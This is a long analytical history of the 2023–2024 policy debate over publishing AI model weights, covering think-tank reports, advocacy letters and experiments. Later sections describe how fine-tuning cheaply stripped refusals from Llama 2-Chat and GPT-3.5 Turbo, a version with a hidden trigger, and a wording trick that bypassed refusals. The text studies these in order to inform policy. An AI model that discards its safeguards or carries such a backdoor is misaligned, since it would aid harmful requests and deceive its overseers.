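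The definition of a frontier model is also a problem because it compares a model with the current state of the art. A model leaves the category when competitors catch up, even if it is just as dangerous as before. Seger and colleagues had avoided the word "frontier" for this reason. The website gives GPT-4 as an example of an advanced model, so OpenAI could in principle have published GPT-4's weights after testing and still followed the guidance.

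Meta could accept this quite easily. The website lists Llama among the advanced models. Joelle Pineau, Meta's head of AI research and vice-chair of Partnership on AI's board, praised the guidance as one of the most comprehensive frameworks for releasing models openly. According to the press release, Partnership on AI (2023) had also consulted OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and GovAI. Getting them all to support the guidance was an achievement, but it probably limited how strict the guidance could be.

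Partnership on AI did not later add a list of practices for publishing frontier models. Its *Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment* (2024) has three frameworks, one for publishing advanced models and two for frontier models that developers keep behind an interface or use internally.

### The scientists' paper

Also in October, 24 researchers published *Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress*, a short consensus paper on the dangers of advanced AI. They included the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, and Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, who had both testified to the Senate in July. The paper did not mention open release, but several of its proposals would affect it.

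They wanted regulators to examine advanced systems before deployment for dangerous capabilities, such as breaking into computers or making pandemic pathogens widely accessible. A developer could still publish a model that passed. They also wanted developers to be legally accountable for harm they could reasonably have foreseen and prevented. It is unclear how this would apply to developers of open models, who can do little to prevent misuse after publishing but could have prevented it by not publishing.

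The strictest proposals concern "exceptionally capable future AI systems", such as models that could escape human control. Bengio and colleagues wrote that governments must be prepared to license the development of these systems, control access to them, and require security strong enough to keep out hackers working for a state. Publishing a model's weights would give those hackers access to them, so the security requirement would amount to a ban on open release of these systems until better protections existed.

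In a revised version, Bengio and colleagues added that governments should be able to halt deployment as well as development. They also wanted companies to have to show that their plans were acceptably safe, which places the burden of proof on companies. Seger and colleagues had left open who should bear it. An open developer would find that burden harder to meet than a closed one, because its plan would have to account for what strangers might do to the model.

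None of this was aimed at the models Meta was publishing. The researchers wanted governments to reserve the closest scrutiny for a few systems trained on billion-dollar supercomputers, and to spare small, predictable models and academic research from undue bureaucracy.

### Rating the risk at each level of access

The Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank in the San Francisco Bay Area, published *How Does Access Impact Risk?* (Brammer, 2023) on 13 December. Brammer set out to show where each kind of risk appears on the range from closed to open. She adapted Solaiman's scale into seven levels. The main addition was a research interface, which shows users more about how a model works than an ordinary interface does but does not let them alter the model.

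Over six months, the institute surveyed and interviewed people from AI companies, universities, governments and think tanks, and held closed meetings of a working group. The group then debated and revised a rating for each of six risks at each level.

| Risk | Fully closed | Paper published | Ordinary interface | Research interface | Download with approval | Download by anyone | Fully open |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
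| Companies cutting corners to compete | Low | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium-high | High | High |
| Malicious use | Low | Low | Low-medium | Medium | Medium-high | Medium-high | High |
| Abilities the developer did not foresee | Low | Low-medium | Low | Low | Medium-high | Medium-high | High |
| Failure to enforce rules | Low | Low | Low | Low | Medium | Medium-high | High |
| AI acting without human control | Low | Low | Low | Low | Medium | Medium-high | High |
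| Reinforcing bias | Medium-high | Low | High | Medium-high | Medium | Medium | Medium |

Bias is the exception to the general trend. Brammer rated the ordinary interface worst because millions of people may use a hosted chatbot without being able to see how it produces its answers. Greater openness helps outsiders find the bias, although people may keep using the old version after the developer corrects the problem.

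The ratings are judgements rather than measurements. Brammer acknowledged that no known study had found an AI acting without human control in the relevant sense, so that row is the working group's best guess. The row on unforeseen abilities is also speculative, and the first row assumes a winner-takes-all market. Brammer also treated unknowns as increasing risk, which is a reasonable precaution, but it means some of the high ratings partly reflect ignorance.

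The table also leaves out how capable the model is. By these ratings, fully releasing a weak model carries a high risk of malicious use, while offering an interface to a very powerful one carries a low-to-medium risk. Partnership on AI's guidance is more useful to a developer on this point because it varies with both the model and the type of release.

The distinction between the levels is also questionable. Brammer wrote that developers of downloadable models typically withhold something, "such as the model's training datasets or model weights". But nobody can run a model without its weights, and Meta gave them to approved users of OPT-175B, her example of a gated download. If a downloadable model includes its weights, it is not obvious why also publishing the training data should further increase the risk of malicious use.

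Brammer deliberately rated only risks, and left the effect of AI on the balance between cyberattack and defence to a separate project. Her ratings therefore cannot show whether open release does more harm than good. In her conclusion, though, she argued that many of the benefits of openness take time and money from users, companies and regulators, whereas one person or a small group can sometimes do harm with few new resources. This argument is persuasive for rare, extreme harms, but less so for the everyday benefits, which she acknowledged openness had already produced in many cases.

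She did not propose a particular rule, leaving the choice of the most effective measures to the next phase of the project. She thought developers could get many of the same benefits through structured access and similar controls. She also noted that effective regulation would have to deal with models from abroad, such as Falcon.

### Harris's case against exemptions

David Evan Harris, who had worked on responsible AI at Meta, contributed to Brammer's report and published *How to Regulate Unsecured “Open-Source” AI* on 4 December (Harris, 2023). He objected to giving open models special treatment under the law. He wanted governments to regulate them like other high-risk AI, and to hold developers and deployers liable for harm from both intended uses and foreseeable misuses. At the time, the European Union was about to agree its AI Act, which Brammer described as granting broad exemptions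 to open-source models.

Harris called these models "unsecured" and kept "open-source" in quotation marks. His term is practical because it covers Llama 2 whether or not its licence meets the Open Source Initiative's definition. It is also loaded, because it describes openness as a defect, while supporters of open release regard openness as the purpose.

The equal treatment Harris favors could lead to much less open release, even without a law against it. An open developer cannot comply with some duties, such as monitoring users or withdrawing a faulty model. Liability for foreseeable misuse would also discourage publication, since by December 2023 any developer could foresee that some users would remove a model's refusals. Harris's case is strongest against a blanket exemption, which would excuse open developers even from duties they can easily meet, such as testing a model before publishing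 it.

Later writers have made similar arguments. In *Open Shouldn't Mean Exempt*, Atkinson (2025) argued that talk of "democratization" and "innovation" did not justify exempting open models, though he would protect some non-commercial research. More recently, *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, published by Tech Policy Press, called for open and closed models to undergo the same assessments, while acknowledging that some of the most disturbing incidents had involved closed models.

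### How the demands compare

The table lists the demands of 2023 roughly from mildest to strictest, and includes the GovAI report and the licensing proposals for comparison.

| Demand | Who made it | Which models | Who should act |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Assess how access changes the risk | Brammer | Foundation models in general | Developers and policymakers |
| Assess and test before open release | Partnership on AI | Models up to the current state of the art | Developers |
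| Assess, and at first withhold models that are too risky | Seger and colleagues | Highly capable models | Developers and governments |
| Delay open release until safeguards are adequate | Partnership on AI | Models ahead of the state of the art | Developers |
| Delay open release until it is safe, and consider licences | Anderljung and colleagues | Frontier models | Developers and governments |
| Regulate without exemption and impose liability | Harris | "Unsecured" models | Governments |
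| License developers | Blumenthal and Hawley | General-purpose models such as GPT-4, and models for high-risk uses | Congress |
| License development and require security that rules out publication | Bengio and colleagues | Exceptionally capable future systems | Governments |
| Prohibit public release of weights | Elmore | All of Meta's models | Meta |

The proposals would have treated Llama 2 differently. Meta could have published it under the GovAI recommendations, and neither Anderljung and colleagues nor the scientists had models of its strength in mind. Harris would have subjected it to regulation and liability, the senators might have required Meta to hold a licence, and Elmore would have kept it off the internet. She made the strictest demand, about some of the least dangerous models in the table, but she was asking a company to change its policy, not a government to pass a law. None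 of the institutes called for a general ban on open release.

### Who wrote and paid for the documents

Agreement among these documents would be weaker evidence if the same people or funders were behind most of them. 1a3orn had raised this suspicion about Open Philanthropy and the GovAI report, and a reader had replied that Open Philanthropy also funded research that played down the risk.

The criticism is harder to apply to the other institutes. Brammer credited the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation with funding her project, and the Institute for Security and Technology's *Announcing New Philanthropic Support for IST’s AI Foundation Model Access Initiative* confirms the foundation's role. Eight of the 15 members of Partnership on AI's working group worked for technology companies, including Meta, OpenAI and Google. Commercial influence is a more obvious worry there than philanthropic influence,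 and it could have favored either openness or restraint, since some of these companies published their models and others sold access to closed ones.

Some of the same people worked on several of these documents. Markus Anderljung was a lead author of *Frontier AI Regulation*, belonged to Partnership on AI's working group, and contributed to both the GovAI report and Brammer's report. Elizabeth Seger, the lead author of the GovAI report, also contributed to Brammer's, and Brammer took her definition of a foundation model from the GovAI report. Such overlap is common in a small field, and contributors did not necessarily endorse everything in these documents. But the four documents are not four independent judgements, because they partly reflect the same people's opinions.

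## Letters in defence of open release, April to December 2023

The first organised defence of open release came from Europe, where legislators were already drafting a law on AI. In April 2023, before Altman proposed AI licensing to the US Senate, a German non-profit wrote to the European Parliament on behalf of people who publish models. By December, scientists, campaigners, investors and several large technology companies had also signed letters. They all wanted governments to protect open release, but they disagreed about how much regulation open developers should accept.

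### LAION's first letter

The European Commission's original proposal for the AI Act covered only high-risk systems that someone put on the market or into service. A developer who only published a model would have had no duties. Those would have fallen on whoever later built the model into a high-risk system, such as a tool for sorting job applications. The Council, which represents the member governments, and the Parliament both wanted to add rules for more general models. In late April the Parliament seemed likely to exempt most open-source components but not foundation models, according to Open Future's *Concerns Over the Impact of the AI Act on Open-Source R&D* (2023).

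On 28 April, the Large-scale Artificial Intelligence Open Network (LAION) announced its letter to the European Parliament in *A Call to Protect Open-Source AI in Europe* (2023). LAION had published the collection of captioned images that Stability AI used to train Stable Diffusion. The letter's supporters included ELLIS, a network of European AI laboratories, and an association of more than 400 German AI companies.

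*An Open Letter to the European Parliament* predates the Parliament's published position, so it cites no article number. LAION objected to the expected duties on foundation models and called the definition of "general purpose AI" vague. It asked the Parliament to exempt open models, where appropriate, from rules meant for closed models that companies offer as a service. It also wanted duties proportionate to a model's actual risk, and public supercomputers for AI research.

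LAION argued that outsiders can audit open models, that small firms can build on them, and that an organisation can adapt one without sending private data to a supplier. It also feared that Europe would come to depend on a few foreign companies. Open release only partly solves that problem, because a European firm that builds on Llama 2 still relies on Meta to publish the next version.

LAION wanted the public supercomputers partly so that scientists could test "the highest-risk systems" in "a sandbox environment with robust security controls". This arrangement is close to what Shevlane called structured access. LAION did not say whether anyone should publish such systems after the tests.

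Zuzanna Warso of Open Future, a think tank that supports open source, shared LAION's worry about stifling research. But she wrote that foundation models have inherent risks that rules for applications cannot fully address, so developers need to use safeguards during research and development.

### The July paper by GitHub, Hugging Face and others

On 26 July, Creative Commons (2023) announced a much more precise paper, *Supporting Open Source and Open Science in the EU AI Act*, which it had written with GitHub, Hugging Face, EleutherAI, LAION and Open Future. The Parliament had by then adopted its text of the Act, and the six organisations objected to particular clauses.

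| Clause in the Parliament's text | What it did | The objection |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Article 2(5e) | Exempted open-source components, but not foundation models | It took away the exemption where open developers most needed it |
| Article 2(5d) | Exempted research, but not testing in real-world conditions | It could stop researchers from offering public demonstrations |
| Article 28b(2)(a) | Called for independent experts to help assess risks | Developers might have to pay auditors, although anyone can examine an open model |
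| Article 28b(2)(d) | Required records of the resources used in training | Only the owner of the computers can measure this accurately |
| Article 28b(2)(f) | Required a quality management system | This takes legal staff and a finished product, which volunteers usually lack |
| Article 28b(3) | Required developers to keep documents for ten years | An informal group may have nobody to make responsible |

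EleutherAI was a good example of the last difficulty, because for nearly three years it had been a volunteer group without a legal entity. The objections are much weaker for Meta, which has lawyers, auditors and its own computers.

The six organisations proposed basic duties on risk assessment, data governance, documentation and transparency for every foundation model on the market or in service, rather than asking for a complete exemption. The heavier duties would apply only to models that companies deploy commercially or that pass a threshold set by a new European AI Office. *Frontier AI Regulation*, published the same month, also relied on a threshold, but mainly to bring the most powerful models under control, whereas the six organisations wanted to spare small developers the heavier duties.

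They also wanted the Act to state that posting components in a public repository does not count as putting them on the market. Together, the two requests leave it unclear whether a group that only publishes weights would have even the basic duties.

Their best evidence for openness concerned Lensa, an app that turns photographs of people into illustrations. A reporter found that it produced sexualised pictures of women. Lensa used Stable Diffusion, which was trained on LAION's published images, so the reporter could search those images and find some that made such pictures more likely. But the search required access to the training data, which developers of downloadable models often keep private.

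### LAION's second letter

On 21 September LAION sent the Parliament a second letter, *Recommendations to the EU Parliament regarding the EU AI Act*, with the support of ELLIS's board and Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist. LAION now asked legislators to favour open models over closed ones and to regulate mainly the applications that people build on models. Like the first letter, this one named no clause, but following its recommendations would have meant removing most of Article 28b for open developers.

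LAION justified the request by calling open models "inherently safer than closed-source counterparts". Its summary, *Towards a Transparent AI Future* (2023), compared them with Linux, the open-source operating system. It added that sharing models saves energy because fewer developers have to train similar ones. It also argued that secrecy gives no lasting protection, because other developers quickly reproduce what a closed model can do. This last point agrees with the examples in *Frontier AI Regulation*, in which capabilities spread within about two years, but it does not show that a delay of that length is worthless.

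### The Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness

Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, published the *Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness* on 31 October, the day before the British government's AI Safety Summit opened. The statement is about 350 words long and does not name any model, company or law.

The signatories conceded that open models "come with risks and vulnerabilities", since criminals can abuse them and unprepared developers can deploy them badly. But they argued that proprietary technology carries the same risks, and that public access and scrutiny make technology safer. They mainly objected to the idea that tight, proprietary control of foundation models is the "only path" to protecting society from large-scale harm, which they called "naive at best, dangerous at worst". They also warned that rushing into the wrong kind of regulation could concentrate power and damage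 competition.

They wanted investment in "a spectrum of approaches", from open source to open science, with three aims:

- to help independent researchers understand what AI can do and what harm it might cause
- to increase public scrutiny and accountability, by helping regulators adopt tools to monitor large AI systems
- to make it easier for new developers to enter the field, if they focus on responsible AI

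A developer could contribute to the first two aims without publishing the weights of its most powerful model, for instance by giving researchers and regulators special access. The third depends more on open weights, though not necessarily those of the most capable models.

The signatories also acknowledged holding "different views on how open source AI should be managed and released". This allowed people who disagreed about a good deal to sign the same letter, but the number of signatures therefore does not show how many of them wanted any particular model published.

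Mark Surman of Mozilla and Camille François of Columbia University, the letter's first two signatories, wrote in *A Third Way on AI* (7 November 2023) that more than 1,500 others had signed. The letter's site has since shown 1,821 signatures, over four-fifths of which had arrived within about a week of the launch.

The statement's page names 82 signatories before a link to the full list. They include researchers such as LeCun, Arvind Narayanan and the security expert Bruce Schneier, and company executives such as Arthur Mensch of the French developer Mistral and Julien Chaumond of Hugging Face. Staff of two digital rights groups, the Electronic Frontier Foundation and Access Now, also signed, as did the digital ministers of France and Taiwan, Jean-Noël Barrot and Audrey Tang. Eight of the 82 gave Mozilla as an affiliation, three gave Mistral, two gave Meta, and none gave OpenAI, Google or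 Anthropic.

Stefano Maffulli of the Open Source Initiative signed the letter alongside two people from Meta, although his organisation denied that Meta's Llama 2 was open source. One of the two, Joelle Pineau, had praised Partnership on AI's guidance a week earlier. That guidance advised developers to begin by restricting access to frontier models, so she evidently saw no conflict between it and the letter.

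### The Joint Statement and the GovAI report

The Joint Statement appeared a month after *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*. Compared point by point, the two are less opposed than readers often assume.

| Joint Statement | Seger and colleagues | Do they conflict? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Open models carry risks, and so do closed ones | People misuse both, but open release makes misuse easier | Only about how much difference openness makes |
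| Public access and scrutiny make technology safer | True of much software, but doubtful for highly capable models | Yes |
| Proprietary control is not the only path to safety | Outside testers, the public and governments should also have a role | No, except for models too dangerous to publish |
| The wrong regulation can concentrate power | Regulation may be necessary, but industry could capture the regulator | Mainly about emphasis |
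| Openness helps research and accountability | It does, but developers can provide some of the same benefits in other ways | About how good the substitutes are |

The direct contradiction between the signatories and Seger and colleagues is over public access. The signatories made a general claim about technology and supported it only by saying that people had seen it "time and time again". Seger and colleagues gave tentative reasons for expecting highly capable models to be an exception, and the signatories did not address them.

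The signatories argued against a view of proprietary control that Seger and colleagues did not hold. The GovAI report accepted that open release had so far done more good than harm, recommended outside evaluation, and expected that some withheld models would become safe to publish later. Even Holly Elmore, who wanted Meta to stop releasing weights, was campaigning for a pause in AI development, not for companies to build powerful models in private. The signatories' criticism is stronger for the few models that Seger and colleagues would have withheld. Every proposed alternative to open release for those models leaves the weights with the developer or people it has approved, so outsiders depend on the developer's cooperation.

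Seger and colleagues spent much of their report on claims that the signatories of the Joint Statement did not make. They argued that some future models would be too dangerous to publish at first, but a person could believe this and still sign the statement. They also argued that downloading a model gives people no say in what its developer does next, whereas the signatories had claimed only that openness helps outsiders scrutinise developers.

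Surman's own views show how much the two sides could agree on. In his *Written Submission* to a Senate forum on 8 November, Surman (2023) opposed a restrictive licensing regime because it would make a few companies AI's gatekeepers. But he accepted binding rules for open developers and thought it reasonable to ask every project to meet minimum standards for responsible release. He was sceptical of regulating only applications, since some faults arise during training and the model's developer is usually best placed to correct them. On this point he was closer to Seger and colleagues than to LAION's second letter.

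### From open-source software to model weights

The claim that openness improves safety relies heavily on the history of open-source software. Martin Casado, a partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, told the Senate in a written statement that thousands or even millions of people "pore over each line" of open-source code (Casado, 2023).

People cannot read model weights the way they read source code. The July paper by GitHub, Hugging Face and the others acknowledged that source code is typically enough to explain what ordinary software does, but that understanding an AI system requires knowing how its developer trained it. Publishing only a model's weights therefore gives outsiders less information than publishing a program's source code. Developers cannot read the weights either. Amodei of Anthropic later wrote that "we do not understand how our own AI creations work", in an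 essay quoted by Tech Policy Press.

Outsiders can still find flaws by experiment, and having the weights helps. Surman's example was the attack on closed chatbots that Seger and colleagues had treated as a risk of open release.

The comparison with software is weakest for deliberate misuse because, as Seger and colleagues had noted, people who exploit a flaw in a model have a reason not to install the corrected version. It works much better for other faults. Surman and François pointed out that open source had caught critical bugs in the tools programmers use to develop AI. Those tools are ordinary software, so the usual argument applies in full. It applies in part to a model's biases or its tendency to leak private data, because a company that builds on the model has good reason to want these corrected, though retraining may correct them only partially. The signatories' claim is therefore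 reasonable for accidents and everyday faults, but they needed another argument for deliberate misuse, the GovAI report's main concern.

AI has since made it harder for open-source programmers to follow their own practice of keeping a flaw secret until they have a patch. In September 2026 Schneier (2026), one of the signatories, quoted a developer whose AI agents could find a flaw from only a rough idea of it, before the patch was public. The developer concluded that open-source projects would have to change how they respond to security problems.

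### The letter to President Biden

On 30 October, President Biden signed an executive order on AI that included reporting requirements for some AI companies. The order called published models "dual-use foundation models with widely available weights" and gave the Commerce Secretary until the following July to recommend what to do about their benefits and risks, according to *Meta and IBM face off against Google and Microsoft* (O'Brien, 2023).

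On 3 November, academics, investors and heads of start-ups published a letter of protest organised by Andreessen Horowitz, according to *The Stifling Potential of Biden’s Executive Order on AI* (2024). The signatories feared that the order would hold back innovation and offered to discuss rules that would let open-source AI develop. Stars and Stripes (2023) named Mensch of Mistral, Amjad Masad of the software company Replit and Tobi Lütke of Shopify among them. Casado told the newspaper that reporting to the government would probably make new technology harder and more expensive to develop.

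The letter also contained a serious error. Its signatories wrote that people worried about AI safety often call models a "black box", whose reasoning nobody can follow, but that "recent advancements in the AI sector have resolved this issue", which ensured the integrity of open-source models. If this had been true, the comparison with software would have held, because a developer could have inspected a model's weights for dangerous behaviour before publishing them.

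Researchers had not solved the problem. If Anyone Builds It's *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?*, a web page by prominent critics of advanced AI development, quotes Neel Nanda as saying that almost any machine-learning researcher should have known the statement was false. Nanda leads a Google DeepMind team that studies the inside of models. LeCun and the programmer John Carmack had both signed the letter. According to the same page, Carmack later called the statement "clearly incorrect" and said he had not proofread it. Casado repeated the claim to the Senate on 6 December and admitted it was untrue only when pressed.

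Some defenders of open release viewed Biden's order more favourably than the investors did. Surman and François found encouraging elements in it and welcomed the study of open weights. In *What the executive order means for openness in AI*, Narayanan, Kapoor and Bommasani called it "good news on paper" but warned that much would depend on the details. In an interview with Axios (2024) the following February, Ben Horowitz, a co-founder of the investment firm, still called the order's approach to open source "stunningly obviously regulatory capture".

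### Andrew Ng's campaign

Andrew Ng, who founded Google's deep learning research division and teaches at Stanford, made the bluntest accusation of regulatory capture. He said, as quoted in Platformer's *Biden seeks to rein in AI*, that some large technology companies did not want to compete with open source, "so they're creating fear of AI leading to human extinction". LeCun made a similar accusation against OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

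In mid-November, Ng (2023) wrote in *Keep Open Source Free!* that governments should neither outlaw open-source software nor pass rules that stifle it. None of the institutes that urged restraint had proposed outlawing it, so his warning about stifling rules was more relevant to them. Ng complained that the draft AI Act would impose onerous reporting duties on anyone who develops a foundation model, including those who intend to publish it. Like LeCun, he wanted governments to regulate applications instead, such as a medical device that uses a model to interact with patients.

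Ng also argued that restrictions on open release would hurt most countries, because much of the world's generative AI talent and technology was in the United States and barriers to sharing would make it harder for other countries to catch up. This may help explain why French and Taiwanese ministers signed the Joint Statement.

He acknowledged that some Americans wanted to slow the spread of open models to keep them from the country's adversaries, but thought this would sacrifice too much, because AI's beneficial uses, like electricity's, far outweigh the harmful ones. That may well be true of AI as a whole, but it doesn't show that a developer should publish a particular model, since people could get many of the benefits through a hosted version.

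### The AI Alliance and the question of motive

On 5 December IBM and Meta launched the AI Alliance, a group that promotes open science and open-source AI. According to O'Brien, its members included Dell, Sony, the chipmakers AMD and Intel, and several universities and start-ups. OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Anthropic already had their own industry group, the Frontier Model Forum.

Some of the Alliance's members had a commercial interest in open release, since chipmakers and computer makers can expect to sell more hardware if more organisations run their own models. IBM's head of government affairs, Chris Padilla, compared the dispute to IBM's old rivalry with Microsoft, which he said had always opposed open-source programs that could compete with Windows or Office. Closed developers had commercial interests too, and Sutskever of OpenAI had acknowledged in April that there were commercial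 incentives against open source.

Investors also supported open release. Meta (2023) published a statement supporting Llama in July, and seven people from Andreessen Horowitz signed it. In a later letter to a legislator, the firm wrote that it managed investments in nearly 100 AI companies, including open-source developers. The July statement praised the opening of "today's Llama models", so its signatories had not committed themselves to the release of every later Llama model.

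Many of the Joint Statement's signatories had no model to sell. The Electronic Frontier Foundation and Access Now are advocacy groups, and Schneier and Narayanan have long studied the security and social effects of technology. Mozilla is harder to classify because it is a charitable foundation that owns a technology company and had set up its own AI laboratory.

The policies people asked for are a better guide to their positions than their affiliations are. Surman wanted a federal privacy law, strong competition rules and liability shared fairly among the companies that build and use a model. He also warned legislators that some companies were using talk of openness "as a facade" for their own interests, and that a large company releasing models as part of its business strategy could bear more regulation than a small non-profit. Andreessen Horowitz and its co-signatories mainly wanted fewer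 government requirements. The day before the AI Alliance launched, a group of advocates wrote to the White House, worried that large technology companies would use AI to entrench their dominance (Tech Oversight, 2023). They shared the investors' stated fear of monopoly but wanted the government to act to prevent it.

Some people backed more than one of these letters, just as some names recur across the institutes' reports. LeCun supported LAION's second letter, the Joint Statement and the letter to Biden, and Mensch signed the last two. Repeated signatures from the same person therefore cannot count as separate judgements.

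Some companies have since changed sides. In July 2026 Microsoft joined Meta, IBM and Andreessen Horowitz among about 25 signatories of a letter against "premature restrictions" on open-weight models (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI signed later, but Anthropic and Google were not on the list (TechRadar, 2026). The companies again argued that openness improves security because more researchers can inspect models and fix their weaknesses. The change of position suggests that the companies' views on openness depend partly on what they are selling at the time, though it does not affect the merits of their argument.

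## The experiments cited for restraint and the demand to measure added risk, October 2023 to 2024

The letters and reports of 2023 relied mainly on arguments and forecasts, because researchers had published few experiments on what people could do with an open model. In October 2023, two teams measured how cheaply someone could remove the refusals from Meta's Llama 2, and a group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) tested whether the altered model would help people plan a biological attack. Critics replied that the MIT experiment could not show how much the model added to what people could already find online. RAND and OpenAI published studies that measured this difference in January 2024. Meanwhile, academics and open-source developers broadened the criticism, arguing that any open release should be judged by how much risk it adds.

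### The cost of removing refusals

Meta had not trained the first LLaMA to refuse requests, so researchers needed a newer model to test how well refusals survive an open release. In July 2023 Meta published Llama 2-Chat, a version of Llama 2 extensively trained to hold conversations and refuse harmful requests.

In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) experimented on the smallest Llama 2-Chat, which has 7 billion weights, and on GPT-3.5 Turbo, a closed model that OpenAI lets customers fine-tune on its servers. They collected 330 harmful requests, 30 for each of 11 kinds of use that Meta's and OpenAI's policies prohibit, and had GPT-4 rate the harmfulness of every answer from 1 to 5. The table gives the share of answers rated 5.

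| Examples used for fine-tuning | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama 2-Chat |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 1.8% | 0.3% |
| 10 harmful examples | 88.8% | 50.0% |
| 100 harmful examples | 91.8% | 80.0% |
| 10 examples with no openly harmful content | 87.3% | 72.1% |
| The data Stanford had made for Alpaca | 31.8% | 16.1% |

The rates before fine-tuning ranged from 0% to 5.5%, depending on the general instructions the researchers gave the models. Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on the ten harmful examples cost less than 20 cents.

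The last row covers training by people who mean no harm. Alpaca's data consist of everyday instructions and answers, yet training on them weakened the refusals. Qi and colleagues suggested that a model may partly forget its safety training, or that training it to be more helpful makes it less cautious. A company that adapts a model for its customers could therefore lose some safeguards without noticing.

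The results for GPT-3.5 Turbo complicate the case against open release. OpenAI never released the model's weights, but fine-tuning broke down its refusals at least as thoroughly as Llama 2-Chat's. OpenAI's screening of training data flagged none of the 100 harmful examples. These results suggest that letting outsiders fine-tune a model endangers its safeguards whether or not they can download it.

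A closed developer has more ways to respond. It can improve its screening, add safety examples to every customer's training data, or stop offering fine-tuning. When Qi and colleagues added 100 safety examples to the 100 harmful ones, GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate fell from 91.8% to 23.0%, a large improvement but still far above the original 1.8%. They also produced a version that looked safe in testing, with a rate of 4.2%, but reached 63.3% when requests contained a hidden trigger. The researchers had warned OpenAI before publishing. OpenAI could keep working on these defences, while Meta could only recommend them to people who had downloaded Llama 2.

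The largest Llama 2-Chat model, with 70 billion weights, cost little more to alter. Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish (2023), in *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B*, spent less than $200 on generating training data and renting one processor. Meta's version refused 744 of their 783 harmful requests (95%), while their altered version refused five (0.6%). The altered version also scored slightly higher than the original on two tests of general ability, so removing the refusals had not noticeably damaged the model. They spent less than one eight-thousandth of the GovAI report's lowest estimate of the cost of training the original model.

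Ladish had predicted a wave of spam and phishing after the first LLaMA leaked. His group now acknowledged that existing models could do only limited harm and worried mainly about future ones. The experiments support this caution, because they measured whether a model would answer, and an answer can sound harmful without being useful to a criminal. One of the published samples was an invented newspaper article denying the dangers of smoking, which a competent writer could have produced without a model.

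Lermen and colleagues also tried a simple wording trick on the unaltered models, which then refused only 35% to 55% of the requests in a second test. People who could not fine-tune a model could therefore already bypass about half of its refusals. Having the weights also let a determined person remove the rest.

These studies largely settled whether users could fine-tune away a model's safety training. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, written by supporters of open release, accepted that they could, and the problem persisted in newer models. *RefusalGuard* (2026), for instance, reported that ten harmful examples cut refusals in Google's small Gemma 2 model to below 30%. Lermen and colleagues recommended that developers assess the risks of fine-tuning before releasing weights, which Meta's paper on Llama 2 had not discussed. Seger and colleagues had given the same advice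 a month earlier. But the advice leaves open how much harm a person could do with a model that no longer refuses.

### The MIT experiment on pandemic viruses

Gopal, Helm-Burger and colleagues (2023), in *Will releasing the weights of future large language models grant widespread access*, tried to answer that question for biological weapons. Most of them worked at MIT or at SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation. They recruited 17 people in the Boston area, from complete non-experts to graduate students in synthetic biology, for a hackathon in which participants played terrorists trying to obtain a virus that had caused a past pandemic. The researchers chose a virus they thought was unlikely to cause a severe pandemic today.

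Each participant questioned two versions of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2-Chat side by side for one to three hours. One was Meta's version. Outside developers had spent about $200 fine-tuning the other to answer everything, and the researchers had then spent about $20 training it further on virology papers. Participants could also search the web for papers and other material the models mentioned.

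The researchers told the participants to state their evil intentions openly. A real terrorist would be more discreet, but the researchers wanted to imitate a future model whose safeguards work almost perfectly. A 2023 model might answer a dangerous question that sounded innocent, but even Llama 2-Chat would usually refuse someone who announced a plan for mass murder. Eleven of the 17 participants followed this instruction closely.

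Meta's version rejected nearly all of the openly malicious requests, while the altered version nearly always tried to help. All but one of the participants found the altered version much more helpful. Nobody gathered everything needed to obtain the virus, though one person came very close, and several learned that obtaining it would be feasible for someone with the right laboratory skills. Both models invented facts and references, which wasted much of the participants' time. The researchers, who knew which answers to ignore, could get the altered version to explain the easiest route in half an hour. They found that Meta's version contained the same information, but they could extract it only by laboriously working around its refusals.

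Gopal and colleagues concluded that publishing the weights of more capable future models would spread the ability to acquire pandemic viruses, "no matter how robustly safeguarded" the models were. They proposed liability rather than a ban. Developers who publish weights, or fail to protect them from theft, would be liable for any resulting catastrophe above a set number of deaths or amount of damage, regardless of who caused it. Owners of nuclear power plants already bear a stricter liability of this kind.

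Developers would also have to carry insurance. A model with no biological ability would cost little to insure, but insuring a dangerous one might cost so much that its developer could not publish it. Insurers would want good tests, and in setting premiums they would make the judgement about risk that the GovAI report had left to developers and governments. One critic objected that this was effectively a ban, because few people would have released open-source software in 1995 if the law had required them to insure against catastrophe. The proposal set a high threshold for damage partly to avoid this, but it would still depend on insurers being able to price a disaster that had never happened.

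### The dispute over the missing control group

The MIT experiment compared a model that refused with one that did not. It had no control group using only web search, so it could not show whether either model had made the task easier for the 17 participants than a search engine would have. 1a3orn also criticised the paper in *Propaganda or Science*, the November 2023 post that examined the GovAI report's biological sources. The researchers had themselves worked out from published sources how to obtain the virus, so an expert could do it without a model.

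1a3orn illustrated the problem by imagining that nobody had invented good web search until 2020. Worried researchers could have run the same experiment with a search engine, found that people learned alarming things from it, and called for restrictions on it. Few readers would accept that conclusion, and 1a3orn thought the argument against open models had the same weakness.

The post also questioned a change to the paper. Critics had complained that the researchers trained the altered model on virology papers and then blamed the model for the virology knowledge it contained. In a second version, dated 1 November, Gopal and colleagues added that this training had not appreciably improved the model. If this is true, the criticism is much weaker, but they gave no measurements to support it.

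Gopal and colleagues defended themselves in the paper by denying that models provide "information that is otherwise unattainable". People routinely ask a chatbot for things they could look up, because it is quicker and the answers are easier to understand. If that convenience helps honest biologists, it could also help a terrorist judge whether a plan is feasible. This is a sensible reason to expect some effect, but the size of the effect is what matters for policy, and a control group would have helped measure it.

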